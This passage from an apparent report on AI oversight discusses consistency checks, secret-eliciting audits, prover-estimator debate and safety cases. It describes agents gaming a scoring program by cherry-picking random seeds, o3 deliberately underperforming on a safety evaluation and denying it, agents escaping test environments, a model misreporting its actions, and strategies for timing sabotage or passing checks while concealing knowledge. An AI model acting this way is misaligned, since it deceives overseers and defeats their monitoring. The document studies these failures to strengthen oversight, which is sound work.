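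One of the agents' methods, which recovered 0.93, combines weak labels with consistency in several steps:

1. It trains a CCS probe on the strong model's activations.
2. It uses the teacher's labels to decide which end of the probe means "better".
3. It trains the strong model mainly on examples where the probe and the teacher agree, since at least one of them must be wrong on the rest.
4. It adjusts the model further to make its judgments confident and consistent when the two replies swap places, so that the probability that A is better and the probability that B is better add up to one.

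The teacher's labels are often wrong, but they are informative enough to choose between the two readings of the probe. Agreement between the probe and the teacher also helps to identify the more reliable labels, if the two don't make the same mistakes.

However, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a program that scored them against the correct answers. The methods used no correct labels, but the agents used the scores to decide which methods to keep. Some agents exploited this by trying many random starting points and reporting the one that happened to score best. Overseers of a superhuman system would not have such scores.

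A fairer test applies a method to a task that played no part in its selection. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to judging math and code, changing only the settings. The best one worked on both. The other worked on math but failed on code, where the strong model's initial judgments, which it relied on, were much less accurate. The researchers also tried a method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training data. This method had earlier recovered 0.78 of the gap, but here it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they didn't draw out the larger model's judgments well enough, because they had asked it only to choose between A and B without reasoning first.

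## Testing the checks against an adversary

Passing a check is stronger evidence if somebody tried hard to make the system fail it. In adversarial testing, a person or a program searches for failures instead of relying on a random sample to reveal them. People use the term for three activities, which support different claims.

| Activity | What the adversary does | What a good result adds to a certificate |
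|---|---|---|
| Contradiction search | Looks for questions on which the system contradicts itself | Contradictions are hard to find for a searcher with that method and budget |
| Built-model test | Trains a model to withhold something the testers know, then tries an oversight method on it | The method can find withheld knowledge in models of that kind |
| Debate | Sets a second AI system to expose flaws in the first one's answer before a judge | An opponent of similar ability could not show the judge a flaw |

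### Searching for contradictions

In the chess experiments, a deliberate search found serious contradictions several times as often as random sampling did. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Let *s* be the chance that the search would find a serious contradiction if the system had one. By Bayes' rule, finding nothing multiplies the odds that the system has one by 1 − *s*. If the probability was 50% before the search, finding nothing lowers it to 9% when *s* is 90%, but only to 44% when *s* is 20%.

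Overseers can estimate *s* by running the same search on systems with known contradictions, although a newer system's contradictions may be harder to find. Even a perfect search would show only that the answers are consistent, not that they are true.

### Quirky models

To test whether an oversight method can tell truth from a consistent falsehood, researchers need a system that they know has the right answers but gives false ones. After working with CCS, Farquhar and colleagues called for better test cases of this kind. They wanted developers of such methods to show at least that the features they find track only knowledge, and that the knowledge belongs to the system being tested. The distractors that Canavan and colleagues planted were one such test. Another is to train a model to answer wrongly on cue.

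Mallen and Belrose did this in 2023 with 96 "quirky" models. They trained each of eight open language models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, separately on 12 sets of two-choice questions. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In addition problems, for example, the mistake was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, which meant accepting 31 + 42 = 83 and rejecting 73.

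A probe trained on Alice's questions could be detecting either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two match on Alice's questions but differ on Bob's. In the most demanding test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates an overseer who can check only easy answers and has to rely on the method where the system's answers are untrustworthy.

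The researchers measured what share of a performance gap each probe recovered. The gap ran from an AUROC of 0.53, for a probe trained on Bob's labels, to 0.87, for a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The best probe scored 0.79, recovering about three-quarters of the gap. On questions no harder than those used in training, the best probe recovered 89%.

| Method | Questions used for training | Share of the gap recovered |
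|---|---|---|
| Probe with correct labels, on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 36% |
| CCS | All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 15% |

CCS did moderately well on questions that an overseer could have labeled anyway. It did badly on the full set, where a method that needs no labels should have had the advantage. One plausible reason is that the full set contains Bob's rule, a rival feature with the same consistency as truth. Wording mattered too. On one model, Mistral 7B, CCS recovered 67% of the gap when every question followed the same template and none when the templates varied.

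The consistency-based probes rarely switched to predicting the model's output, and their accuracy on Alice's easy questions was a good guide to their accuracy on Bob's hard ones. Probes trained on labels were more accurate but less predictable, and those applied to the model's later layers sometimes reproduced Bob's mistakes.

Mallen and Belrose also tried a method that flags suspicious answers without trying to recover the right ones. It records the usual pattern of probe readings on Alice's easy questions and measures how far a new question departs from it. The best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. They may partly be detecting the name itself, since the best detectors scored between 0.83 and 0.90 even on three sets where the model behaved similarly under both names.

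### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built models that use a fact while denying that they know it. One model, for example, gives advice suited to a woman but, when asked, replies that it has no information about the user's gender. Another gives hints about a secret word that it never writes, and a third follows a coded instruction that it won't reveal. In tests, the models used their secrets about as well as ordinary models given the secret in the prompt. A separate model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret.

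The most effective methods needed only the model's text. They gave the model a passage that already seemed to be disclosing the secret and let it continue. Methods that read activations also helped the auditor consistently, but less. The researchers expected little from cleverly worded direct questions, because they had trained the models to resist them. That training had apparently not covered being given a revealing passage to continue.

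*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, such as excessive deference to the user or secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator did best with tools that had other models write a wide range of prompts. Its success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Models that learned their behavior from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations, and better adversarial training against confessing made auditing harder.

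Suppose a method exposed the hidden behavior in all 56 models. If these were 56 independent trials, an overseer could say with 95% confidence that the method succeeds on more than about 95% of such models. But models with the same behavior may be easy or hard to expose for the same reasons. Treating each of the 14 behaviors as one trial gives a more cautious figure of about 81%. Both figures apply only to models built in the same ways.

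### Whether the results carry over

An oversight method can look better than it is when it is tested on models built for the test. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 such models with the originals they were finetuned from. The differences in activations revealed what each model had been trained to do, even on unrelated text. Such traces would probably be much weaker in a system trained on varied data for many purposes. To weaken them, Cywiński and colleagues mixed the training data for two of their three model families with ten times as much unrelated conversation.

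Building a model to test a method can also make the method look worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism* that training a model for a single behavior can damage its general abilities. They studied the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they most favor. Across 19 models with planted quirks, how much general knowledge a model kept had a correlation of 0.76 with how clearly the logit lens revealed its quirk.

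The researchers then retrained 80 models from another collection by a gentler method, keeping the same hidden rules. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities improved most. They also recommend blending a built model with the original:

weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights.

The model shows the full planted behavior at q = 1 and is the original model at q = 0. A value in between can keep most of the behavior while undoing some of the damage.

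A more direct approach is to use models that were not built for a test but still withhold information. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used open models from Chinese developers, who train them to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts. For example, Qwen3 models often give false answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but occasionally give correct ones, so they evidently have the information. The test had 90 questions, and an uncensored model supplied the facts for the answer key.

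Several methods worked here too. The most reliable were having the model continue plain text instead of replying as an assistant, showing it examples of truthful answers, and training it to be honest about unrelated topics. The strongest methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none removed every false answer.

When Casademunt and colleagues asked a censored model to judge whether its own answers were true, it did nearly as well as an uncensored model. It therefore gave false answers and then classified many of them as false. An overseer can see this contradiction without an answer key.

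This is encouraging evidence that results on built models can carry over, but the test conditions made contradictions easier to find. The researchers preferred questions that the model sometimes answered truthfully, and a model that always told the same false story would have been harder to catch. There is also no sign that the developers had trained the models to make their later judgments match their earlier answers. Every question was about facts people already know, so the test can't show how well the methods would work on knowledge that only the system has.

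### Debate before a judge

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge decides which is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value, and the writer defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer challenges a step that relies on a software library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the installed version is different. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program.

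Each exchange in a debate narrows the dispute until it reaches something the judge can check. In effect, the debaters find an anchor case for the answer. An overseer who runs random checks has to guess which related questions would expose an error. In a debate, an opponent who may know as much as the system chooses the questions instead.

Cross-examination adds a consistency check. The opponent or the judge asks a fresh copy of the debater a question. The copy hasn't seen the debate, so it can't adjust its answer to suit the argument. Courts separate witnesses for a similar reason. If the copy contradicts the debater, the judge needs no expertise to see that one of them is wrong. But copies of one model are not independent, so their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

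### Flaws that neither side can find

Early experiments with debate revealed a serious weakness. A dishonest debater can split a false argument into parts so that everyone knows one part is wrong but nobody can tell which. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and a standard example involves prime numbers.

Suppose a debater claims that 8,633 is prime, though it is 89 × 97. A number that isn't prime must have a factor greater than 1 and no larger than its square root, which here is just under 93. The debater therefore splits the claim into three parts: there is no factor from 2 to 31, none from 32 to 61, and none from 62 to 92. The last part is false, and the opponent can show this by finding the factor 89.

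If the number were the product of two secret primes with hundreds of digits each, a quick test would show both debaters that it isn't prime, but no known method could find its factors in a reasonable time. The opponent would know that the debater had made a false claim about at least one range of numbers, but not which one. It would probably challenge a true claim and lose, even though it was right about the original question.

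### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by no longer requiring the opponent to locate the flaw. One system, the prover, answers the question and divides its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question that a person can judge. In each round, the prover receives

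reward = rᵏ × a × (outcome − p),

and the estimator loses the same amount. Here *p* is the estimator's probability, and *a* is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The round number *k* counts down to zero, and *r* is less than 1, so later rounds are worth more.

In the last round, the outcome is a person's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, it comes from a random draw based on the estimator's own probabilities for the next set of subclaims. The prover can therefore profit in those rounds only if the estimator's probabilities at one level conflict with those at the next. The protocol is a chain of consistency checks with an anchor case at the end.

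Suppose an argument has ten subclaims and fails if any of them is false. Both systems know that exactly one is false, but neither can tell which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the whole argument no chance, which is perfectly consistent. If the prover picks a subclaim at random, says that 90% is too low and has a person judge it, its expected reward is

0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0.

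The prover gains nothing from a flaw that neither side can find.

#### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee has two parts. Let *d* measure how many levels of subclaims the debate goes through, and let ρ measure how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims. An honest prover can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does, if it can answer every question that its argument raises. For any prover, honest or not, there is also an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to

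P(the prover's answer is correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a margin of error. Rearranging this gives a lower limit on accuracy:

P(correct) ≥ ρᵈ⁺¹ × (average payoff − η).

If ρ is 4 and *d* is 2, an honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/64. If a prover's reward against this estimator is 1/64 and η is one-twentieth of that, its answers are correct at least 95% of the time. The 95% bound doesn't assume that the prover is honest or that its argument is stable.

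Stability means that if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. If a random 100 of those 400 are wrong, the majority disappears. Each of the 400 then has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 4.

A mathematical proof is much more fragile. If it needs all of its 1,000 steps and one random step is wrong, each step has only a 0.1% chance of being the wrong one, but the proof always fails, so ρ is 1,000. Repeatedly halving the proof lowers ρ to 2 at each level, but takes about ten levels, and 2¹¹ is about 2,000. When the only available arguments are too fragile, the protocol rejects them even if they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. The protocol is therefore a poor fit for long proofs like those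 in the October manuscripts.

The estimator's computation also grows in proportion to 1/η². With a ρ of 4 and η kept at one-twentieth of the honest payoff, this factor is about 1.6 million when *d* is 2 and 6.7 billion when *d* is 5. Another factor, 2³ᑫ for *q* subclaims per round, is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The researchers describe the estimator's computation as comparable to the prover's, which is true in the sense used in complexity theory, but it may be too large to run in practice.

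A second theorem applies when training reaches an equilibrium in which neither system can do appreciably better. If the prover's arguments are also almost always stable and within its knowledge, the prover is right with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is again a chosen margin. The theorem does not establish that ordinary training methods would reach that equilibrium. An earlier preprint had an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects with a new definition of stability.

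The theorems also treat human judgment as correct on the basic questions. The "correct" answer is the one people would reach if they could check the whole argument. If people are wrong about those questions, the protocol rewards a prover for agreeing with them, so a debate cannot distinguish the truth from a mistake that its judges share.

### A reporter that learned to look consistent

The hardest case is a system that is consistent because its developers trained it to pass consistency checks. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show, and a component called the reporter answers questions about what is really happening. Developers train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to judge.

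As with the weather reporter, a reporter that answers from the system's own understanding does as well in this training as one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ if a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the video still shows it in place.

One proposal is to penalize inconsistencies between situations. Suppose tampering occurs in two nearly identical situations but is visible on the video in only one. A reporter that predicts human beliefs will mention tampering only in that one, and a person who compares the answers may notice the inconsistency. There are so many possible comparisons that keeping a false story consistent across all of them could take a great deal of work. If so, answering honestly might be the easiest way for the reporter to avoid the penalty.

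Christiano and colleagues then argue against their own proposal. The training could instead produce a reporter whose answers merely look consistent under the checks that people can apply. They suspect that a strategy for producing such answers always exists, because otherwise consistency would be enough to determine the truth. The earlier count of consistent sets of answers supports this suspicion.

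They also suspect that the strategy could be easy for a very capable system. Its difficulty depends mostly on how complicated the human picture of the world is, and the system's own picture may be far more complicated. They call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might still make honesty much easier than the strategy.

### Why training on a check uses it up

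Suppose developers have 100 candidate systems. Ten of them report the truth and always pass a certain check, while each of the other 90 has a 10% chance of passing. If the developers keep only the systems that pass, they will have the ten truthful ones and about nine others, which raises the truthful share from 10% to about 53%. Running the check again on the same questions would not raise it further, because the same systems would pass again.

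Training can be worse than selection because it changes the systems. If the developers adjust every failing system until it passes, all 100 will pass. If the adjustment only taught the 90 untruthful systems to look consistent, the truthful share is still 10%. Before training, a pass multiplied the odds that a system was truthful by 1/0.1 = 10, but afterward it multiplies them by 1. The training may instead have made some of the 90 truthful, but the developers can't tell how many from the same check.

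The finding of Sheshadri and colleagues that better training against confessing made auditing harder points the same way.

### Holding checks back

Overseers can keep some checks out of both training and selection, and use them only at the end. Suppose they apply a new check to the 19 remaining systems, and each of the nine untruthful ones again has a 10% chance of passing. About one will pass along with the ten truthful ones, which raises the share of truthful systems from 53% to 92%. But if the nine passed the first check because they had a complete false account, they may all pass the second one too, and the share would stay at 53%.

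The best checks to hold back are therefore unlike those used in training. In the prompting experiment, GPT-4 improved on one rule but not on others, so a different rule can expose a system that has learned to satisfy only one. Recent anchor cases are stronger checks because they can contradict a false account even when it is perfectly consistent. A probe not used in training could also help, as long as developers don't then train the system until the probe stops finding problems.

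Held-back checks become less informative with repeated use. If developers change a system after each failure and try again, and an untruthful system has a 10% chance of passing each time, it has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A certificate should therefore state how many attempts came before the pass. Publishing the questions can also make the checks less informative, since the questions may end up in the training text of later systems. These are good reasons for a separate team to keep the checks and regularly write new ones.

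Secrecy doesn't help if a system can tell that it is being tested. Cywiński and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it. The quirky models are a simpler example, because an overseer who tested them only with Alice's name in the prompt would have found nothing wrong. Overseers can draw their questions from real requests and compare a system's consistency in tests and in ordinary use. A clear difference would be a reason not to rely on even good test results.

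## Using consistency evidence in a safety case

Developers who have tested a system in these ways still have to decide whether to use it. They can set out their reasons in a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that such arguments are already common in aviation and nuclear power.

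*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework for arguing that advanced AI systems are safe. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it from causing one, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, a developer might instead defer to credible AI advisers. Consistency evidence is mainly relevant to the arguments from trustworthiness and deference, because both depend on whether a system's answers are true and honest. Consistency checks can also support control, since a violation can trigger an alarm.

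### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, build their case from four kinds of element:

- A claim is a statement that the case has to establish.
- Evidence is a test result, a proof, an expert survey or other information that supports a claim.
- An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of narrower claims, is enough to establish a claim.
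- A defeater is a statement that, if true, would make the evidence invalid or insufficient.

A developer who can't show that a system's answers are true may show instead that they are consistent. This replaces one claim with another that is easier to support, and any such replacement needs a side-claim explaining why the new claim captures what mattered in the old one. Here, the side-claim has to be one of the further assumptions that connect consistency to truth, such as the assumption that errors are independent.

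Listing defeaters helps expose missing premises. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) does this for a safety case about a company called RobotCorp. The case's top claim has a numerical target of 1 in 10,000, and one open defeater is that nobody has derived this number or assessed how confident anyone should be in it. Another is that one of the control measures has no standard precedent, so past practice can't show how effective it needs to be. Both objections would apply to a developer who declared a system safe because it violated consistency rules on fewer than 1% of questions. There is no established practice for deciding what violation rate is low enough.

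### What OpenAI asked for in September 2026

On September 28, 2026, after several incidents in which its agents broke out of their test environments, OpenAI published guidelines for its own safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

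The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model. Under the guidelines, developers should review training data, attack their own containment systems to find gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity. They should also monitor agents live and pause a run automatically before it does harm.

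Several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

Two of the technical guidelines matter a great deal for consistency evidence. First, developers should track whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, and stop if it does so too often, because a low violation rate is weak evidence about ordinary use if the model can tell which questions are part of a check. Second, automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning during training, so that the reasoning remains a check the model has not been trained to pass.

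thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, called the full version a good aspirational list but doubted that carrying out all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The objection seems right as far as the argument is concerned. A list of safeguards is evidence, and a safety case must also explain why that evidence is enough. OpenAI apparently made progress over the following weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, lists safety cases among the processes it has introduced, and describes a safety review before each new stage of development. It also says that the company relies heavily on containment during research because it can't yet fully rely on alignment, meaning a model's tendency to act as people intend.

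### Five claims a developer might make

The table lists five claims in rough order of how much a developer would need to establish them.

| Claim | Assumptions | Supporting evidence | Defeaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| These answers contain an error | The rule is valid and the answers rest on the same information | A single violation | A faulty rule or a recording mistake |
| Violations are rare on this kind of question | Future questions resemble the sample, and the system behaves the same way outside tests | Few violations in a large random sample | Someone chooses questions to cause violations, or the system recognizes the test |
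| Answers are mostly true | The checkable cases represent the rest, or a known rule connects them | Correct answers on random anchor cases | Errors concentrate where nobody can check |
| No answer in a dangerous class is false | People can recognize every answer in the class and verify each one | A separate proof or check for every answer | One false answer, or a dangerous answer that nobody put in the class |
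| The system does not conceal what it knows | It has definite beliefs, and the test methods work on it as they did on other models | Methods that exposed withheld knowledge in similar models find none | Developers trained the system against those methods, or it holds knowledge they cannot read |

Consistency alone can support only the claims in the top two rows. A developer who wants to claim that answers are mostly true has to add anchor cases or some other link to the truth.

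A claim about a dangerous class of answers is much harder to support than a claim that the average error rate is low. Suppose the class is statements that a software update is safe to install on hospital equipment. If about 30,000 randomly chosen statements were checked and all were true, the developer could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 such statements are false. If the system makes a million of them, up to 100 could still be false. To claim that none is false, the developer has to verify every statement before anyone acts on it, as a team could do with formal proofs for some kinds of software. The statement being proved would also have to correctly express what "safe" means for the equipment.

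The claim that a system does not conceal what it knows is hard to support for another reason. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) concerns systems that hide their capabilities and objectives while pursuing harmful goals. Good behavior in tests is weak evidence that a system is not doing this, because a system that was would try to pass. Contradictions between a system's answers could reveal concealment, but their absence could mean either that it is hiding nothing or that it is hiding something well.

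### A worked example with lemmas

A lemma is a smaller result that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger one. Suppose an AI system has judged 10,000 lemmas true or false. Formal checking can settle 7,000 of them, with some effort for each, but the other 3,000 are too hard. The developer wants to claim, with 90% confidence, that at most 100 of the 10,000 verdicts (1%) are wrong.

The argument divides the claim into one about the simpler lemmas and one about the harder ones. The team picks 600 of the simpler lemmas at random, settles them formally and finds no mistakes. This shows with 95% confidence that at most 35 of the 7,000 verdicts on simpler lemmas (0.5%) are wrong. The claim therefore holds if at most 65 of the 3,000 verdicts on harder lemmas (about 2.2%) are wrong.

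The team could settle all 7,000 simpler lemmas and correct every mistake, but that would only raise the number of errors it could tolerate on the harder ones from 65 to 100.

Consistency partly links the two groups. If the system calls a hard lemma true but a formal check shows that one of its special cases is false, the verdict on the lemma must be wrong. The system also can't be right to call a lemma false if a formally proven result implies it.

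Let *q* be the share of wrong verdicts on harder lemmas that such tests would expose. The team tests 1,000 randomly chosen verdicts on harder lemmas and finds no conflict. With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.3% of these verdicts are both wrong and exposed by the tests, so

error rate on harder lemmas ≤ 0.3% / q.

Each of the two bounds has at most a 5% chance of failing, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. The table shows how the result depends on *q*.

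| Share of wrong verdicts that the tests expose (*q*) | Highest error rate on harder lemmas | Highest error rate overall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 14% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 6.0% | 2.2% |
| 0% | 100% | 30.4% |

The case succeeds if *q*, the share of wrong verdicts that the tests would expose, is at least 14%. The team can't determine *q* from the passed tests, but could estimate it from hard lemmas that mathematicians have since settled, by checking what share of the system's wrong verdicts on those lemmas the tests would have caught. Those lemmas were probably easier than the ones that remain open, so this estimate may be too high.

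A false lemma can have many true special cases. The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39, but at 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Someone who could check only the first forty cases would find nothing to contradict the lemma that the formula always gives a prime.

Now suppose the system has misunderstood a definition that matters only in the harder lemmas. It applies the mistaken definition everywhere, so its answers about those lemmas are consistent with each other and with anything formal checking can establish. If this makes 5% of its verdicts on the harder lemmas wrong, it has given 150 wrong verdicts, and its overall error rate is at least 1.5%. Both tests would still produce the same results as if the claim were true.

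Expert mathematicians might be able to supply the missing evidence. If they settled 137 randomly chosen harder lemmas by hand and the system was right about all of them, the team could conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate on the harder lemmas is below 2.2%. This would be slow, and the experts could make mistakes too, but the team would not have to estimate *q*. If nobody can settle the harder lemmas by any means, the developer should restrict the claim to the simpler ones.

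### The safety case based on debate

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues is a useful precedent because it tries to justify trusting answers that people can't grade. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate and then has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
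2. An agent that plays the game well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a limit, ε, while the agent is in use.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The sketch uses prover-estimator debate, in which the estimator has to give probabilities that are consistent from one level of an argument to the next. The second claim therefore rests partly on consistency, but it also depends on several other premises that consistency can't replace.

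One assumption is that human judgments are reliable on the questions where a debate ends. These judgments are the argument's only connection to the truth. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case. They suggest testing judges on mathematics, where the answers are known, but they list as a defeater the possibility that the results may not carry over to questions nobody can verify. The lemma example has the same weakness.

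Another premise is that a complete debate would lead to the truth. Buhl and colleagues imagine a process, too large to carry out, that explores every argument and counterargument and consults a judge about each. Actual debates are meant to reach the same conclusions with much less work. But even the complete process could be wrong, because some truths may rest on experience that nobody can turn into a step-by-step argument. A researcher's sense of which experiments are promising may be an example.

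False conclusions can also survive if an argument uses a word in different senses in different subclaims, because each subclaim may look correct to a judge who sees it alone. More consistency checking would help. Cross-examination penalizes debaters for conflicts between subclaims at the same level, but prover-estimator debate does not. Buhl and colleagues hope that a later protocol will combine the two methods.

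The first claim needs what Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee, evidence that the agent has not avoided strategies that would have earned it a high reward. An agent might never use a strong counterargument during training, so training would not reinforce it. If both debaters avoided the same counterargument, their debates could look consistent. One idea is to freeze the prover and train the estimator further against it. If the prover's reward barely falls, the prover was probably not benefiting from an opponent that held back. Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to get a robust guarantee.

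The last two claims depend mostly on how the company uses the agent. The agent works in an offline data center for about 12 hours and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data center. Throughout, the company continues to train the agent on debates about its actions. It also trains a separate checker and uses the paper only if it survives several debates. These measures limit the harm from errors that the debates miss. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques, though they consider further research worthwhile.

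### Average error and rare catastrophe

To support the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that sabotage takes a certain number of bad actions and that each error is as harmful as it could be. The developer then estimates how likely the agent is to take that many bad actions in a single run.

Suppose a run has 500 actions, the average error rate is 1%, and sabotage takes 20 bad actions. The average run contains five bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of 20 or more in one run is less than one in a million.

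An agent that chose when to misbehave could do far more damage with the same average error rate. It could take 20 bad actions in one run out of every four and none in the others. Its error rate would be 4% in the bad runs and 1% overall, but any given run would have a 25% chance of sabotage. A 1% limit on each run would rule this out, because no run could contain more than five bad actions. The safety case therefore has to state whether ε is an average over many runs or a limit on each one.

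Resetting the data center is supposed to stop the agent from spreading its sabotage over several runs. Buhl and colleagues warn that separate copies of the agent might still coordinate without communicating, because they may reason in the same way.

When a single bad action could cause a catastrophe, there is no safe number of errors. Buhl and colleagues say that their third and fourth claims then fail. Training can correct the agent only after it has acted, which may be too late. They hope that people will be best at noticing the worst errors, so that the remaining ones are mostly harmless. This is plausible for accidental mistakes, but an agent that wanted to do harm would look for serious errors that people miss.

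In its sketches of safety cases, Anthropic suggests that a safety case should ideally conclude with a bound on the probability of catastrophe. To get from an average rate of consistency violations to such a bound, a developer would first have to connect violations to errors, and then show that the remaining errors could not cause a catastrophe.

### Uses that need no certificate of truth

Even when a developer can't take either of those steps, consistency checks can raise an alarm, help people decide which answers to review, and give a reason not to act on an answer.

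A consistency check can serve as an alarm by comparing what an agent says it did with a record the agent can't alter. The record anchors the check because it shows what happened. OpenAI had a practical reason to want such a check. GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release it cancelled in September 2026, was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. This alarm will miss any misconduct that leaves no contradiction, so it can't replace the other monitoring that OpenAI recommends.

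Checks can also help reviewers choose which answers to review. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and people have time to review 100. If they choose at random, they will find about five of the errors. If a check flags 100 answers and 20 of those are wrong, reviewing the flagged answers finds all 20. The other 900 still contain 30 errors, so 3.3% of the answers that passed are wrong, compared with 5% of the original 1,000.

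Reviewers should spend some of their time on answers that passed the check. If they use 20 of their 100 reviews for a random sample of those answers, they will find about three fewer errors in each batch. But over many batches they will learn how often the check misses an error, which they can't find out from the check alone. They will also be more likely to notice a mistake that the system makes consistently.

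A failed consistency check can be a good reason to withhold trust from an answer even when nobody knows which of the conflicting answers is wrong. Suppose a ministry will evacuate a town if the chance of a flood is above 20%. A system puts that chance at 15%, but in a separate session it puts the chance of no flood at 70%, which implies a 30% chance of a flood. The ministry would evacuate based on the second answer but not the first, so it should get more evidence before relying on either. If the second answer had been 83%, implying a 17% chance of a flood, the two answers would still conflict. But both would put the chance of a flood below the threshold, so the contradiction alone would give the ministry no reason to change its decision.
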